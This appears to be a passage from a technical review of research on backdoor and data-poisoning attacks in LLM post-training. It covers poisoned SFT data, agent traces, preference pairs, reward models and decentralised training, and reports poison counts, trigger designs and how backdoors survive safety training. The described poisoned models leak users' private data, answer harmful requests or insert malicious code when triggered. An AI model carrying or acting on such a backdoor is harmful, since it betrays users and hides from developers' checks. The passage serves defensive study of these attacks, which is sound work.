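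A test set without the phrase would show no drop in accuracy, so the user would not get even the weak warning in the table above. Correctly labeled pairs that contain the phrase weaken the attack. If there were another 300 of them, the swapped pairs would make up a quarter of all pairs with the phrase, and the margin would return to 1.10. Hostile software can count the correct pairs before choosing which ones to swap, whereas an outside contributor who poisons a preference dataset has to guess what else the developer will add.

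### One hostile participant in four

A platform like Entezami and Naseh's handles all of the user's data. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with access to much less. Some projects pool the computers of people who don't know one another. One way to do this is pipeline parallelism, which gives each participant a slice of the model's layers. The first participant turns the text into numbers, processes them and passes the result on. Those in the middle see only numbers, and the last one produces the output.

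Ersoy and colleagues cut Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Meta's one-billion-parameter chat model, into four slices of four layers each and gave the attacker the second slice. The other participants honestly fine-tuned their slices on Finance-Instruct-500k, a public set of conversations about finance. The attacker could not see or change the training examples, so it could not poison the data. Before training, it used the public base model and a public dataset of harmful requests to prepare altered weights for its slice. It then worked these weights into the slice during training.

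The attacker's aim was to make the finished model answer harmful requests when they contain a trigger word. Ersoy and colleagues tested the attack on held-out harmful requests and used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the answers. With the trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was 94%. Even without an attack, finance training weakened the model's safety enough that it gave unsafe answers to about 20% of the requests. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a post by Gensyn, where the two lead authors work, reports that the attacked model behaved much like the unattacked model when the trigger was absent. The backdoor therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the 94%.

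The loss on held-out finance data stayed close to that of a clean run, so developers who monitored only this loss would not have noticed anything wrong.

Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model on safe responses from the same dataset of harmful requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the triggered requests. When they inserted the same altered weights in a cruder way, the safety training erased the backdoor. A result for one attack may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model, trigger and safety data.

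The study covers one small model and one fine-tuning dataset, and the attacker knew which layers it would receive. Ersoy and colleagues argue that an attacker who didn't know could prepare altered weights for every possible slice, though this would take more work. They expect the attack to carry over to reinforcement learning, but they tested only supervised fine-tuning, and they leave methods such as LoRA, which train a small set of added weights, to future work. The only defence they tested was the safety training.

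The help-desk developer trains on one machine and so doesn't face this attacker. For a shared project, the results suggest that a participant can do significant harm without ever seeing the text. Gensyn calls the opposite view a misconception and warns that checking whether the model is learning normally may offer no protection.

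## Experiments that poison supervised fine-tuning data

The attackers in the previous section controlled training software or a training machine. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives an attacker who can only contribute examples the most direct influence over the model, because the attacker writes the whole response and the model learns to reproduce it.

A small calculation shows why a rare trigger helps the attacker. Suppose $a$ examples pair the trigger with the attacker's response and $c$ examples pair it with a proper one. If the model gives the attacker's response with probability $p$ whenever it sees the trigger, and the proper one otherwise, these examples add

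$$-a\log p - c\log(1-p)$$

to the SFT loss. The sum is lowest at $p = a/(a+c)$, so ninety poisoned examples against ten proper ones would lead to an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%. If the trigger appears nowhere else, $c$ is zero and the loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. The rest of the dataset, however large, doesn't enter the formula.

It does matter during training, though. A model that refuses harmful requests will at first treat a triggered request much like any other, so each clean refusal also makes it more likely to refuse triggered requests. The poisoned examples have to teach the model to treat the two differently before training ends. That might take a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the dataset. If it took 1%, an attacker would need 5,000 examples to poison the help-desk developer's 500,000. If 100 examples were enough, they would make up 0.02% of her data.

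### Number or share

Early attacks on instruction data had simpler aims. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan and colleagues made T5, an older Google model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that as few as 100 poisoned examples were enough. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu and colleagues, 2023) showed that poisoned data can force a model to include particular terms in its answers, according to the summary in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025).

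Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of post-training attacks didn't test how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and that many reported only a poison rate. Their team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, set out to vary the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The training data held harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired triggered harmful requests with harmful answers. Each dataset had between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, with equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples, and harmless instructions as the rest. They trained for one pass over the data, ran every setting five times,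 and had GPT-4o judge whether the model complied.

The ASR depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues summarise the Llama runs with a fitted curve,

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples in it. By this curve, an ASR of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The poison rate meanwhile falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. With 50 poisoned examples, the curve gives an ASR of 85% to 86% at either size.

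They found the formula by an automated search and warn that many others would fit over the same range. The formula fairly summarizes how little the clean data mattered, but it is a poor basis for predicting results for a dataset of ten million.

The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Clean data again made little difference, but this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama to reach a high ASR. Souly and colleagues couldn't establish why, because the details of the service aren't public. In a separate test, the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer English questions in German. The ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. (The fitted curve for this test puts the 80% mark at only 32 to 37, perhaps because of rounding in the printed constants. The actual runs are the better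 guide.)

The German test also addresses a weakness in the Llama design, where the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which do little to oppose an attack on refusals. A dataset with thousands of refusals, like the one Sanderson and colleagues built, might resist better. In the German test, every clean example paired an English question with an English answer, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Increasing the number of these examples a hundredfold still offered little protection.

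The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" with respect to dataset size, but other factors change it considerably. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In the German test with 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% ASR from 20 to 90. This effect was much larger than that of the hundredfold change in clean data. Developers can't get a safe number from these experiments, since it would depend on their own settings.

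Souly and colleagues closely examined one Llama model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of which were poisoned. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't, so ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. It also refused 93% of harmful requests containing a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

The poisoned model's accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 95% to 75%. But the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples fell further, to 50%, so a developer who noticed the drop would probably have blamed the fine-tuning itself. Each figure comes from 100 questions.

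### Clean examples after the poison

Souly and colleagues also gave the model all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, then trained it on harmless instructions alone. After 100,000 of these instructions, the ASR was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Clean data aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The team started with two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had acquired the German backdoor from training sets with 90 and 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. To simulate safety training, the team fine-tuned them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these clean examples reduced the ASR sharply, and 100 or more brought it below 30%, though not to zero.

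The stand-in makes defence easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted must rely on her clean data happening to oppose it. Standard safety training might oppose compliance with harmful requests, but it seems less likely to oppose a subtle flaw in generated code.

### How far this supports the pretraining claim

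In the better-known half of the paper, Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The fine-tuning experiments support one part of this claim, that clean data does little to dilute poison. The same pattern appeared with different behaviours and models, and at a different stage of training, so it is unlikely to be specific to gibberish or to training from scratch.

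The fine-tuning experiments provide much weaker support for the claim that large models need no more poison than small ones, because they tested only one open model at one size and one closed model. They also give no reason to treat 250 poisoned examples as a special number. The fine-tuning attacks took about 20 to 90 examples depending on the settings, and they differed in what they trained the model to do.

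### Poisoned traces for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools or operating a web browser. Developers often record a strong "teacher" model doing such tasks and fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on the recordings. Each recording, or trace, lists the agent's observations and the action it took after each one.

Boisvert and colleagues, mostly at the software company ServiceNow, tested three ways to plant a backdoor in such a student. The attacker can contribute poisoned traces, control a web page or tool that the teacher encounters while recording traces, or publish a base model that already has the backdoor. In the main experiments, the trigger makes the agent send the user's private information to the attacker's server and then continue the task. An attack counts as successful only if the information goes to the attacker's address.

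The experiments used two benchmarks, τ-Bench, which tests customer service with tools in a shop or at an airline, and WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on websites. For τ-Bench, the researchers fine-tuned with LLaMA-Factory, so this experiment covers the ordinary use of one of the five libraries. The student models were small models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series and, for some web tests, Llama 3.1 8B.

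Contributed traces worked in both settings:

| Benchmark | Size of clean dataset | Poisoned examples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, shop | 4,000 | 40 | 0% |
| τ-Bench, shop | 4,000 | 80 | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench, shop | 4,000 | 100 | 97.1% |
| τ-Bench, shop | 4,000 | 200 | 99.7% |
| WebArena | about 45,000 | 454 | 99.1% |

On WebArena, 225 examples was the smallest number that gave any success. On τ-Bench, success jumps very steeply between 80 and 100 examples, though repeating the training would probably shift the exact position of the jump.

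Boisvert and colleagues think their numbers extend the finding by Souly and colleagues to agents. The counts of poisoned examples are of the same order, but training on τ-Bench went through the data five times, so the student model was trained on each poisoned example five times rather than once. The team also did not vary the amount of clean data while holding the task fixed, which is necessary to test whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the data.

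Other choices changed the attack success rate (ASR) more than the number of poisoned examples did. With 200 poisoned examples on τ-Bench, the ASR was 47% for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100% for those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. On WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, replacing one trigger with another of about the same length lowered the ASR from 98.2% to 8.4%. The attacker's aim also mattered. A backdoor that sent the agent to the attacker's website reached an ASR of 69%, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, which a user would notice.

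#### Task performance

Boisvert and colleagues report that poisoned agents perform as well as clean ones, so monitoring performance would not reveal the backdoor. Their τ-Bench results mostly support this. "Task success" below is the percentage of shop tasks the agent completed.

| Fine-tuning data | Task success, 3B | ASR, 3B | Task success, 7B | ASR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | – | 22.6% | – |
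| Clean | 36.8% | – | 41.7% | – |
| 5% poisoned | 33.0% | 47.0% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 25% poisoned | 34.5% | 99.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
| 50% poisoned | 29.6% | 100% | 39.1% | 100% |

All six poisoned models complete fewer tasks than the clean model of the same size, by between 2 and 7 points. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so no single gap is convincing, but the consistent direction suggests that poisoning slightly reduces task completion. A developer wouldn't notice the reduction, because she has no clean version of her model to compare with and sees a large improvement over the model she downloaded.

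### A teacher that learns from a hostile page

An attacker who manipulates the teacher's environment needs no access to the training data. The attacker places instructions in a web page or a tool's output, the teacher follows them while recording a trace, and the trace goes into the student's dataset. The web experiment included the quality checks that such pipelines normally use. One model described the goal of each trace, another scored how well the trace matched that goal, and the pipeline kept only high-scoring traces. Even so, 1,242 of about 54,000 examples were poisoned. The τ-Bench dataset had 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000.

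After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 100% on τ-Bench and 91.65% on WebArena. Task success rose from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena.

The trigger in this experiment is the full text of the attacker's instructions, so a student model might follow them even without a backdoor. To check for this, Boisvert and colleagues gave the same text to the students before fine-tuning, and the attack succeeded 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Fine-tuning on poisoned traces made the students far more likely to follow the instructions.

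Part of that increase may have come from the student's general improvement. Before fine-tuning, the WebArena student could complete almost no tasks, so it may also have failed at the steps the attacker wanted. A student fine-tuned on clean traces would have been a better comparison. The test also doesn't show that a harmless-looking phrase alone could trigger the behaviour, as it could with contributed traces. The safest conclusion is that a poisoned environment can train a lasting weakness to one particular set of instructions, which is still dangerous if the attacker's page is online when the student is deployed.

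### Clean fine-tuning and GRPO on a poisoned agent

To imitate a compromised base model, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned half the τ-Bench data or a quarter of the WebArena data used to train student models, then fine-tuned those models on clean examples. For τ-Bench, they used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, 70 of them from the airline tasks and the rest from a public collection of tool calls, and backdoor survival was above 90%. For WebArena, they used a clean version of the same dataset that had contained the poisoned examples, and backdoor survival was 100%.

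These results seem to contradict those of Souly and colleagues, whose Llama backdoors almost disappeared. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. The largest τ-Bench run made about 310 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor. The Llama runs made at least ten times as many updates at fifty times the learning rate. Boisvert and colleagues also tried LoRA at the original learning rate on 500 and 1,000 clean examples. Survival was 100% both times, but those runs were even shorter. Someone who adapts a downloaded agent with a brief fine-tune at a low learning rate shouldn't expect it to remove a backdoor. The τ-Bench runs don't show whether a longer fine-tune would.

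The team also tried reinforcement learning with GRPO. They started from the seven-billion-parameter student whose training data was 5% poisoned, rather than from the heavily poisoned models, and trained it on 200 clean shop tasks. The reward was one for a completed task and zero otherwise.

| Stage | Task success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned SFT model | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After 1 pass of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
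| After 2 passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After 3 passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

So the agent became much better at its job but kept its backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which depends only on the outcome and so doesn't penalise an agent for leaking data if it completes the task.

Another, simpler explanation is that none of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, so the agent presumably leaked almost nothing during training. Even a severe penalty for leaks would then have made little difference. Running GRPO on tasks that contain the trigger, once with each kind of reward, would show how much the reward matters. A real developer couldn't do this without knowing the trigger, so the simpler explanation is more worrying for her.

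### Demonstrations on coding models

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. Digital Trends, drawing on a report in The Register, says she first ran a harmless test, training a model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it produce code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

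One such success shows that a skilled person can carry out the attack with little effort, but it doesn't establish that ten is a typical number of examples. The article doesn't give the model's name, the success rate or the size of the whole training set. The size matters because ten examples that make up an entire fine-tuning set could have a larger effect than ten hidden among half a million, particularly if training repeats them many times. The article also gives no false triggering rate, so it is unclear how selective the behaviour was.

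The result has been obtained more than once. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes fine-tuning backdoors into five open-weight models with different architectures, using a single LoRA adapter for each. The backdoors were meant to make the models insert malicious code into specific projects, and the models otherwise behaved normally. Mada published this on the website of AISLE, a security company that stands to benefit if the threat looks serious.

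In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) also treat poisoned coding agents as a supply chain problem, warning that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution and other malicious activity. The safetensors format can't prevent this, because the backdoor is in the weights. If a developer lets the model run terminal commands, the backdoor can do much the same damage as malicious code in a model file.

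### Measurements before later training

Most of the success rates above were measured right after poisoned SFT. The help-desk developer would go on to preference training and perhaps reinforcement learning, and a high ASR after SFT isn't enough to predict how much of the backdoor would remain. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown an attack that lasts through realistic post-training.

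In one of their smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, with poison mixed in three different ways. All three versions reached an attack success rate (ASR) of nearly 100%, but their ASRs declined at different speeds during further clean training. One version's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. Early measurements can therefore be misleading, though three cases are too few to reveal a rule about how ASR declines, and Souly and colleagues don't propose one.

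A low ASR can also be misleading. The τ-Bench agent trained with 80 poisoned examples leaked data on only 1% of triggered tasks, but that could be enough for later reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model to strengthen the behaviour, because the agent would sometimes leak data and be rewarded for it.

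## Experiments that poison preferences, reward models and automatic rewards

An attacker who poisons a preference dataset often controls only which of two responses is labeled as preferred. In classic RLHF, these false labels must influence two training steps. The reward model must first learn to score the wrong response higher when the trigger is present. PPO must then train the language model to favor such responses, using only responses that the language model generates itself. DPO requires only one step because it trains the language model directly on the preference data.

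### The annotator as attacker

Most later work builds on the experiment in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). The attacker is an annotator who wants a trigger that makes the finished model answer any harmful request. The annotator writes harmful prompts that contain the trigger and marks the more harmful response as the better one. A single annotator could do both because the experiment used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the responses.

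To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr added the trigger to a random share of the roughly 42,500 prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs. They trained reward models from the 7B and 13B versions of Meta's Llama 2 and tested them on about 2,200 pairs, with and without the trigger. The table shows how often the reward model scored the safer response higher.

| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
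|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 212 pairs, both reward models score the harmful response higher more than half the time when the trigger is present. A 7B model that reversed all its judgements would have an accuracy of about 27%, so the reversal is nearly complete at a poisoning rate of 10%. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changes at any poisoning rate, so a developer who tested the reward model on clean pairs would see nothing wrong. The earlier calculation on swapped labels predicts this for a rare trigger, since every pair that contains the trigger has a false label.

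The choice of trigger made little difference to the reward model. Six other triggers, including one a single token long, gave similar results. Poisoning the most harmful pairs instead of random ones didn't help much either.

### Why PPO needed ten times as much poison

Rando and Tramèr then used PPO to train language models against the poisoned 7B reward models. They gave each language model 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and a clean reward model scored the answers. The backdoor appeared only once the attacker poisoned 5% of the pairs, or about 2,130, and became stronger at 10%. It appeared at the same poisoning rate in both sizes of Llama 2.

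These results are distributions of scores, so they don't give an attack success rate (ASR). Average scores on prompts without the trigger did not get worse, and Rando and Tramèr conclude that the models stayed harmless in ordinary use. But in several printed samples, the models trained at 10% poisoning answer an untriggered prompt with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but which a user would notice. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their RLHF runs were brittle and sometimes produced useless text.

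Part of the reason for the gap between 0.5% and 5% lies in the RLHF objective, which has an exact solution. Suppose that, when the trigger is present, the reward model scores a harmful response higher than a refusal by a margin $\Delta$, and treat these as the only two possible responses. The best language model under the objective then satisfies

$$\frac{p_{\text{harm}}}{p_{\text{refuse}}} = \frac{q_{\text{harm}}}{q_{\text{refuse}}}\; e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

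where $q$ is the probability under the reference model, $p$ the probability after training, and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes one harmful response for every 1,000 refusals. A margin of 0.5 raises the chance of a harmful response to about 13%, and a margin of 1 raises it to about 96%. The reward model's confidence therefore matters a great deal, and Rando and Tramèr found that its confidence in the wrong answer grew with the poison rate.

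PPO may also never reach the best solution, because it can reward a harmful response only after the model has written one. If the model again has a one in 1,000 chance of responding harmfully to a triggered prompt, and answers each prompt once, then with 212 triggered prompts there is an 81% chance that it never writes a harmful response during training. With 2,127, the chance falls to 12%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a thoroughly corrupted reward model could still fail to train the language model to respond harmfully.

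Rando and Tramèr used the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO, so a higher poison rate both made the reward model more confident and gave PPO more triggered prompts. To separate these effects, they ran PPO for two passes over the data at a poison rate of 3%. The attack now worked, but less well than with a single pass at 5%, and they conclude that the rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts. The reward model probably matters too, since the 7B reward model was less fully reversed at 3% than at 5%. Training against one fixed reward model with different numbers of triggered prompts would show how much each contributes.

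They also suggest that RLHF resists false labels because it already has to handle disagreement among annotators. This explanation for the gap seems weaker, because the part of RLHF that learns from the labels, the reward model, was easy to corrupt.

A narrower attack needed less poisoned data. When all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough for the model to learn the backdoor during PPO, though the backdoor worked poorly on other harmful topics.

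Reusing prompts helps the attacker, but not every pipeline does it. The help-desk developer takes her prompts for reinforcement learning from a third dataset. If the trigger never appears in that dataset, PPO never directly rewards harmful answers to prompts that contain it, so an annotator who could poison only her preference data might well fail.

### Random and selected poison in DPO

DPO trains directly on the response pairs, so the model can learn from a harmful response without generating it first. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested how much this helps an attacker. They used the same part of HH-RLHF, the same kind of label swap, and three models of about seven billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

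The experiments poisoned either random pairs or those likely to influence training most. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers to 200 prompts from 1 to 5. A clean reward model also scored each answer, and the "reward gap" below is how much more harmful the answers were by its scores when the trigger was present. The figures are for Llama 2 after five passes over the data.

| Share of pairs poisoned | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, selected | Reward gap, random | Reward gap, selected |
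|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that 0.5% of selected poison has about the same effect as 4% to 5% of random poison. GPT-4's ratings support this, but the reward gap supports it less well, since it was 2.46 with selected poison and 4.26 with random poison. With selected poison, Mistral's reward gap after five passes was smaller than Llama 2's at a 0.5% poisoning rate (1.62) but larger at 1% (4.57).

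The paper contrasts the 0.5% poisoning rate that was enough for DPO with the 4% or more that PPO needed in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. However, the 0.5% attack used selected pairs rather than random ones, so the comparison varies the attack as well as the algorithm. With random poison, DPO also needed 4% to 5%. Pathmanathan and colleagues ran no PPO experiments, but they note that Rando and Tramèr gained little from selecting poison by a similar principle. They suspect that the separate reward model in RLHF weakens the effect of well-chosen pairs.

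Selecting influential pairs to poison also requires an attacker with much more access. Pathmanathan and colleagues found these pairs using scores from a model they had trained on the whole clean dataset. The pairs they found for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, so the attacker would have to know which model the victim planned to train. Someone who republishes a popular preference dataset could carry out this attack, as could a hostile training platform like the one Entezami and Naseh built, but an annotator who sees a few prompts a day couldn't.

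A lower $\beta$ made the DPO backdoor stronger, as the formula above suggests, because it lets the model move further from the reference. Attacks without a trigger were far harder, because all the correct labels counteract the swapped ones. Even when Pathmanathan and colleagues chose which pairs to poison, they had to swap 25% of the labels to match the effect of swapping 50% at random.

### Differences between models

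These experiments used only a few models, but Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, ran the same DPO attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They left the SFT data clean, so any backdoor had to come from the preference pairs.

One attack, called content injection, makes the model mention a chosen subject when the prompt contains the trigger. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF by having GPT-4o mini work the subject (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) into the preferred response. They measured success as the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, in the share of triggered answers that mention the subject. The other attack, alignment deterioration, makes answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. They swapped labels on 5% of UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset, and measured how far a reward model's score for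 that quality fell.

Average success at content injection ranged from 0.7 points for Yi 1.5 9B to 81.9 for Qwen 1.5 14B. Deterioration varied less between models but depended heavily on which quality was attacked. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty fell by no more than 12.

The table compares the smallest and largest tested model in each of six families. All figures are averages over four subjects or four qualities.

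| Family and sizes | Injection, smallest | Injection, largest | Deterioration, smallest | Deterioration, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1B and 7B | 9.7 | 15.0 | 13.1 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 10.6 | 8.9 | 20.1 | 24.9 |
| Yi 1.5, 6B and 9B | 2.3 | 0.7 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 66.9 | 12.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4B and 14B | 36.8 | 81.9 | 24.5 | 28.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B and 32B | 8.0 | 54.0 | 16.3 | 33.5 |

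Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed, which is true for content injection. For deterioration, however, the largest model in every family is the most affected, and within Qwen 2.5 the damage increases with size across all six models tested. Some of this may come from the measure, because a larger model that starts out more helpful has more helpfulness to lose. Still, these results don't suggest that a developer would be safer with a larger model.

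A low score on this benchmark also does not mean a model is safe. The main experiments used a single, ordinary-sounding trigger. When Fu and colleagues repeated the Tesla attack on Llama 3 8B with seven other triggers, success ranged from 5 to 97 points. Success also depended on the subject of the attack. With the original trigger, the same model scored 6 points for Tesla and 86 for Trump.

#### Growth with the poison rate

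Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5%. They report that the logarithm of the frequency with which a model mentions the subject rises in a straight line with the rate. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is the frequency and $r$ the poisoned share of the dataset, both written as fractions. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The line gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

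They take this as evidence that even a little poison can change a model dramatically. But an exponential curve is almost flat at low rates and steep at higher ones, which suggests something closer to the opposite. The equation also can't hold at every rate, since a frequency can't exceed 100% and the Tesla line for Qwen 1.5 14B passes that before the rate reaches 5%. At a rate of 3%, the same line predicts about 6%, where the main experiment found a rise of 65 points. The fits show that success can increase very quickly within a narrow range of rates, much as it did between 80 and 100 poisoned traces in the agent experiments by Boisvert and colleagues.

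Changing the training method gave little protection. On Llama 2 7B, average deterioration was 30.0 points with DPO and between 27.6 and 28.6 with three related methods. One of these, rDPO, is designed to tolerate false preference labels. The model deteriorated least with a fourth method, IPO, at 22.7 points. Fu and colleagues think this is partly because IPO is less prone to overfitting. That seems plausible, since a backdoor depends on learning a strong rule from few examples.

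### Triggers that cover a class of inputs

A trigger doesn't have to be one fixed phrase. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues stated a year in every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 in clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned ones. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 when the prompt gave 2024 or 2025. The score was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year appeared in training. It stayed at 63 for 2020 and 2021. The model had apparently learned something like "after 2023" rather than two separate triggers.

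In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a whole class of inputs work as the trigger. Earlier attacks had mostly relied on fixed patterns, and *GREAT* cites several as examples. *BadGPT* (Shi and colleagues, 2023) attacked the reward model, *RLHFPoison* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) altered preference labels to bias what the model wrote, and *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) used a small set of natural phrases as triggers.

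Dutta and colleagues chose violent requests from angry users as their class. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry sentences, kept 560 for testing, attached others to violent prompts in HH-RLHF, and swapped the labels on those examples. They trained six models, mostly with DPO, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 98.5% of a sample of 200. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers picked the "representative" sentences to cover the range of angry language.

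| Poison rate | Trigger in training | ASR, training triggers | ASR, new angry sentences | Harmful answers to normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | one rare word | 71.0% | 47.8% | 23.5% |
| 1% | 100 random angry sentences | 66.6% | 62.4% | 23.6% |
| 1% | 100 representative sentences | 69.3% | 71.7% | 23.7% |
| 10% | one rare word | 87.4% | 51.2% | 28.0% |
| 10% | 2,000 random angry sentences | 82.6% | 63.4% | 28.1% |
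| 10% | 2,000 representative sentences | 86.1% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

With representative sentences, the backdoor worked as well on new angry sentences as on those from training. It also worked on angry sentences about topics absent from the training set, with an attack success rate of 71.8% at the 1% rate. At that rate, a random set of 100 angry sentences achieved most of the gain that representative sentences had over a single rare word, so an attacker could get much of the effect just by varying the wording.

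The backdoor accounts for only part of the 71.7%. The model trained with a rare word as its trigger was not trained to respond to anger, but it gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the angry, violent requests. The difference of about 24 points is a better estimate of what the angry training sentences added at the 1% rate. A clean model tested on the same requests would provide an even better baseline. The last column shows that these models are not very safe to begin with.

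Dutta and colleagues also tested the backdoor in conversation. After the model refused a violent request, the simulated user replied with an angry remark, and within three attempts the model gave a harmful answer 75% of the time. Real users could trigger the backdoor this way without knowing it exists. This case is therefore close to the boundary set by the earlier rule, which calls a weakness a bias if ordinary users would meet it. A tester could also find the backdoor without knowing the attacker's secret, by including angry users in the safety tests.

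### DPO and PPO on the same data

The experiments described so far do not show whether DPO is easier to poison than PPO, because no team had run both with the same attack. Two later tests used the same attack on both, and their results differ.

Sanderson and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen preference pairs and left the SFT data clean. With DPO, Qwen3 1.7B reached an ASR of 92.8% when 1.5% of the pairs were poisoned and 100% at 2%. With PPO, the ASR stayed near zero even at 5%. The paper is inconsistent about which model it used for PPO, so the DPO and PPO results may come from different models.

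Dutta and colleagues found a much smaller gap between DPO and PPO. With representative sentences and a poison rate of 10%, Gemma 2B's attack success rate on new angry sentences was 76.0% after DPO and 69.2% after PPO. At a poison rate of 1%, the rates were 61.7% and 57.3%.

Differences in the SFT data probably explain much of the disagreement. Dutta and colleagues followed Rando and Tramèr's procedure, in which the poisoned examples also enter SFT, so their models could have learned to give some harmful answers before PPO began. Sanderson and colleagues started PPO from a model they had just trained on 4,500 clean refusals. If such a model almost never complies with a harmful request, PPO produces almost no harmful responses for the reward model to reward. DPO doesn't have this problem, since it raises the probability of the harmful response in a poisoned preference pair whether or not the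 model would have written it.

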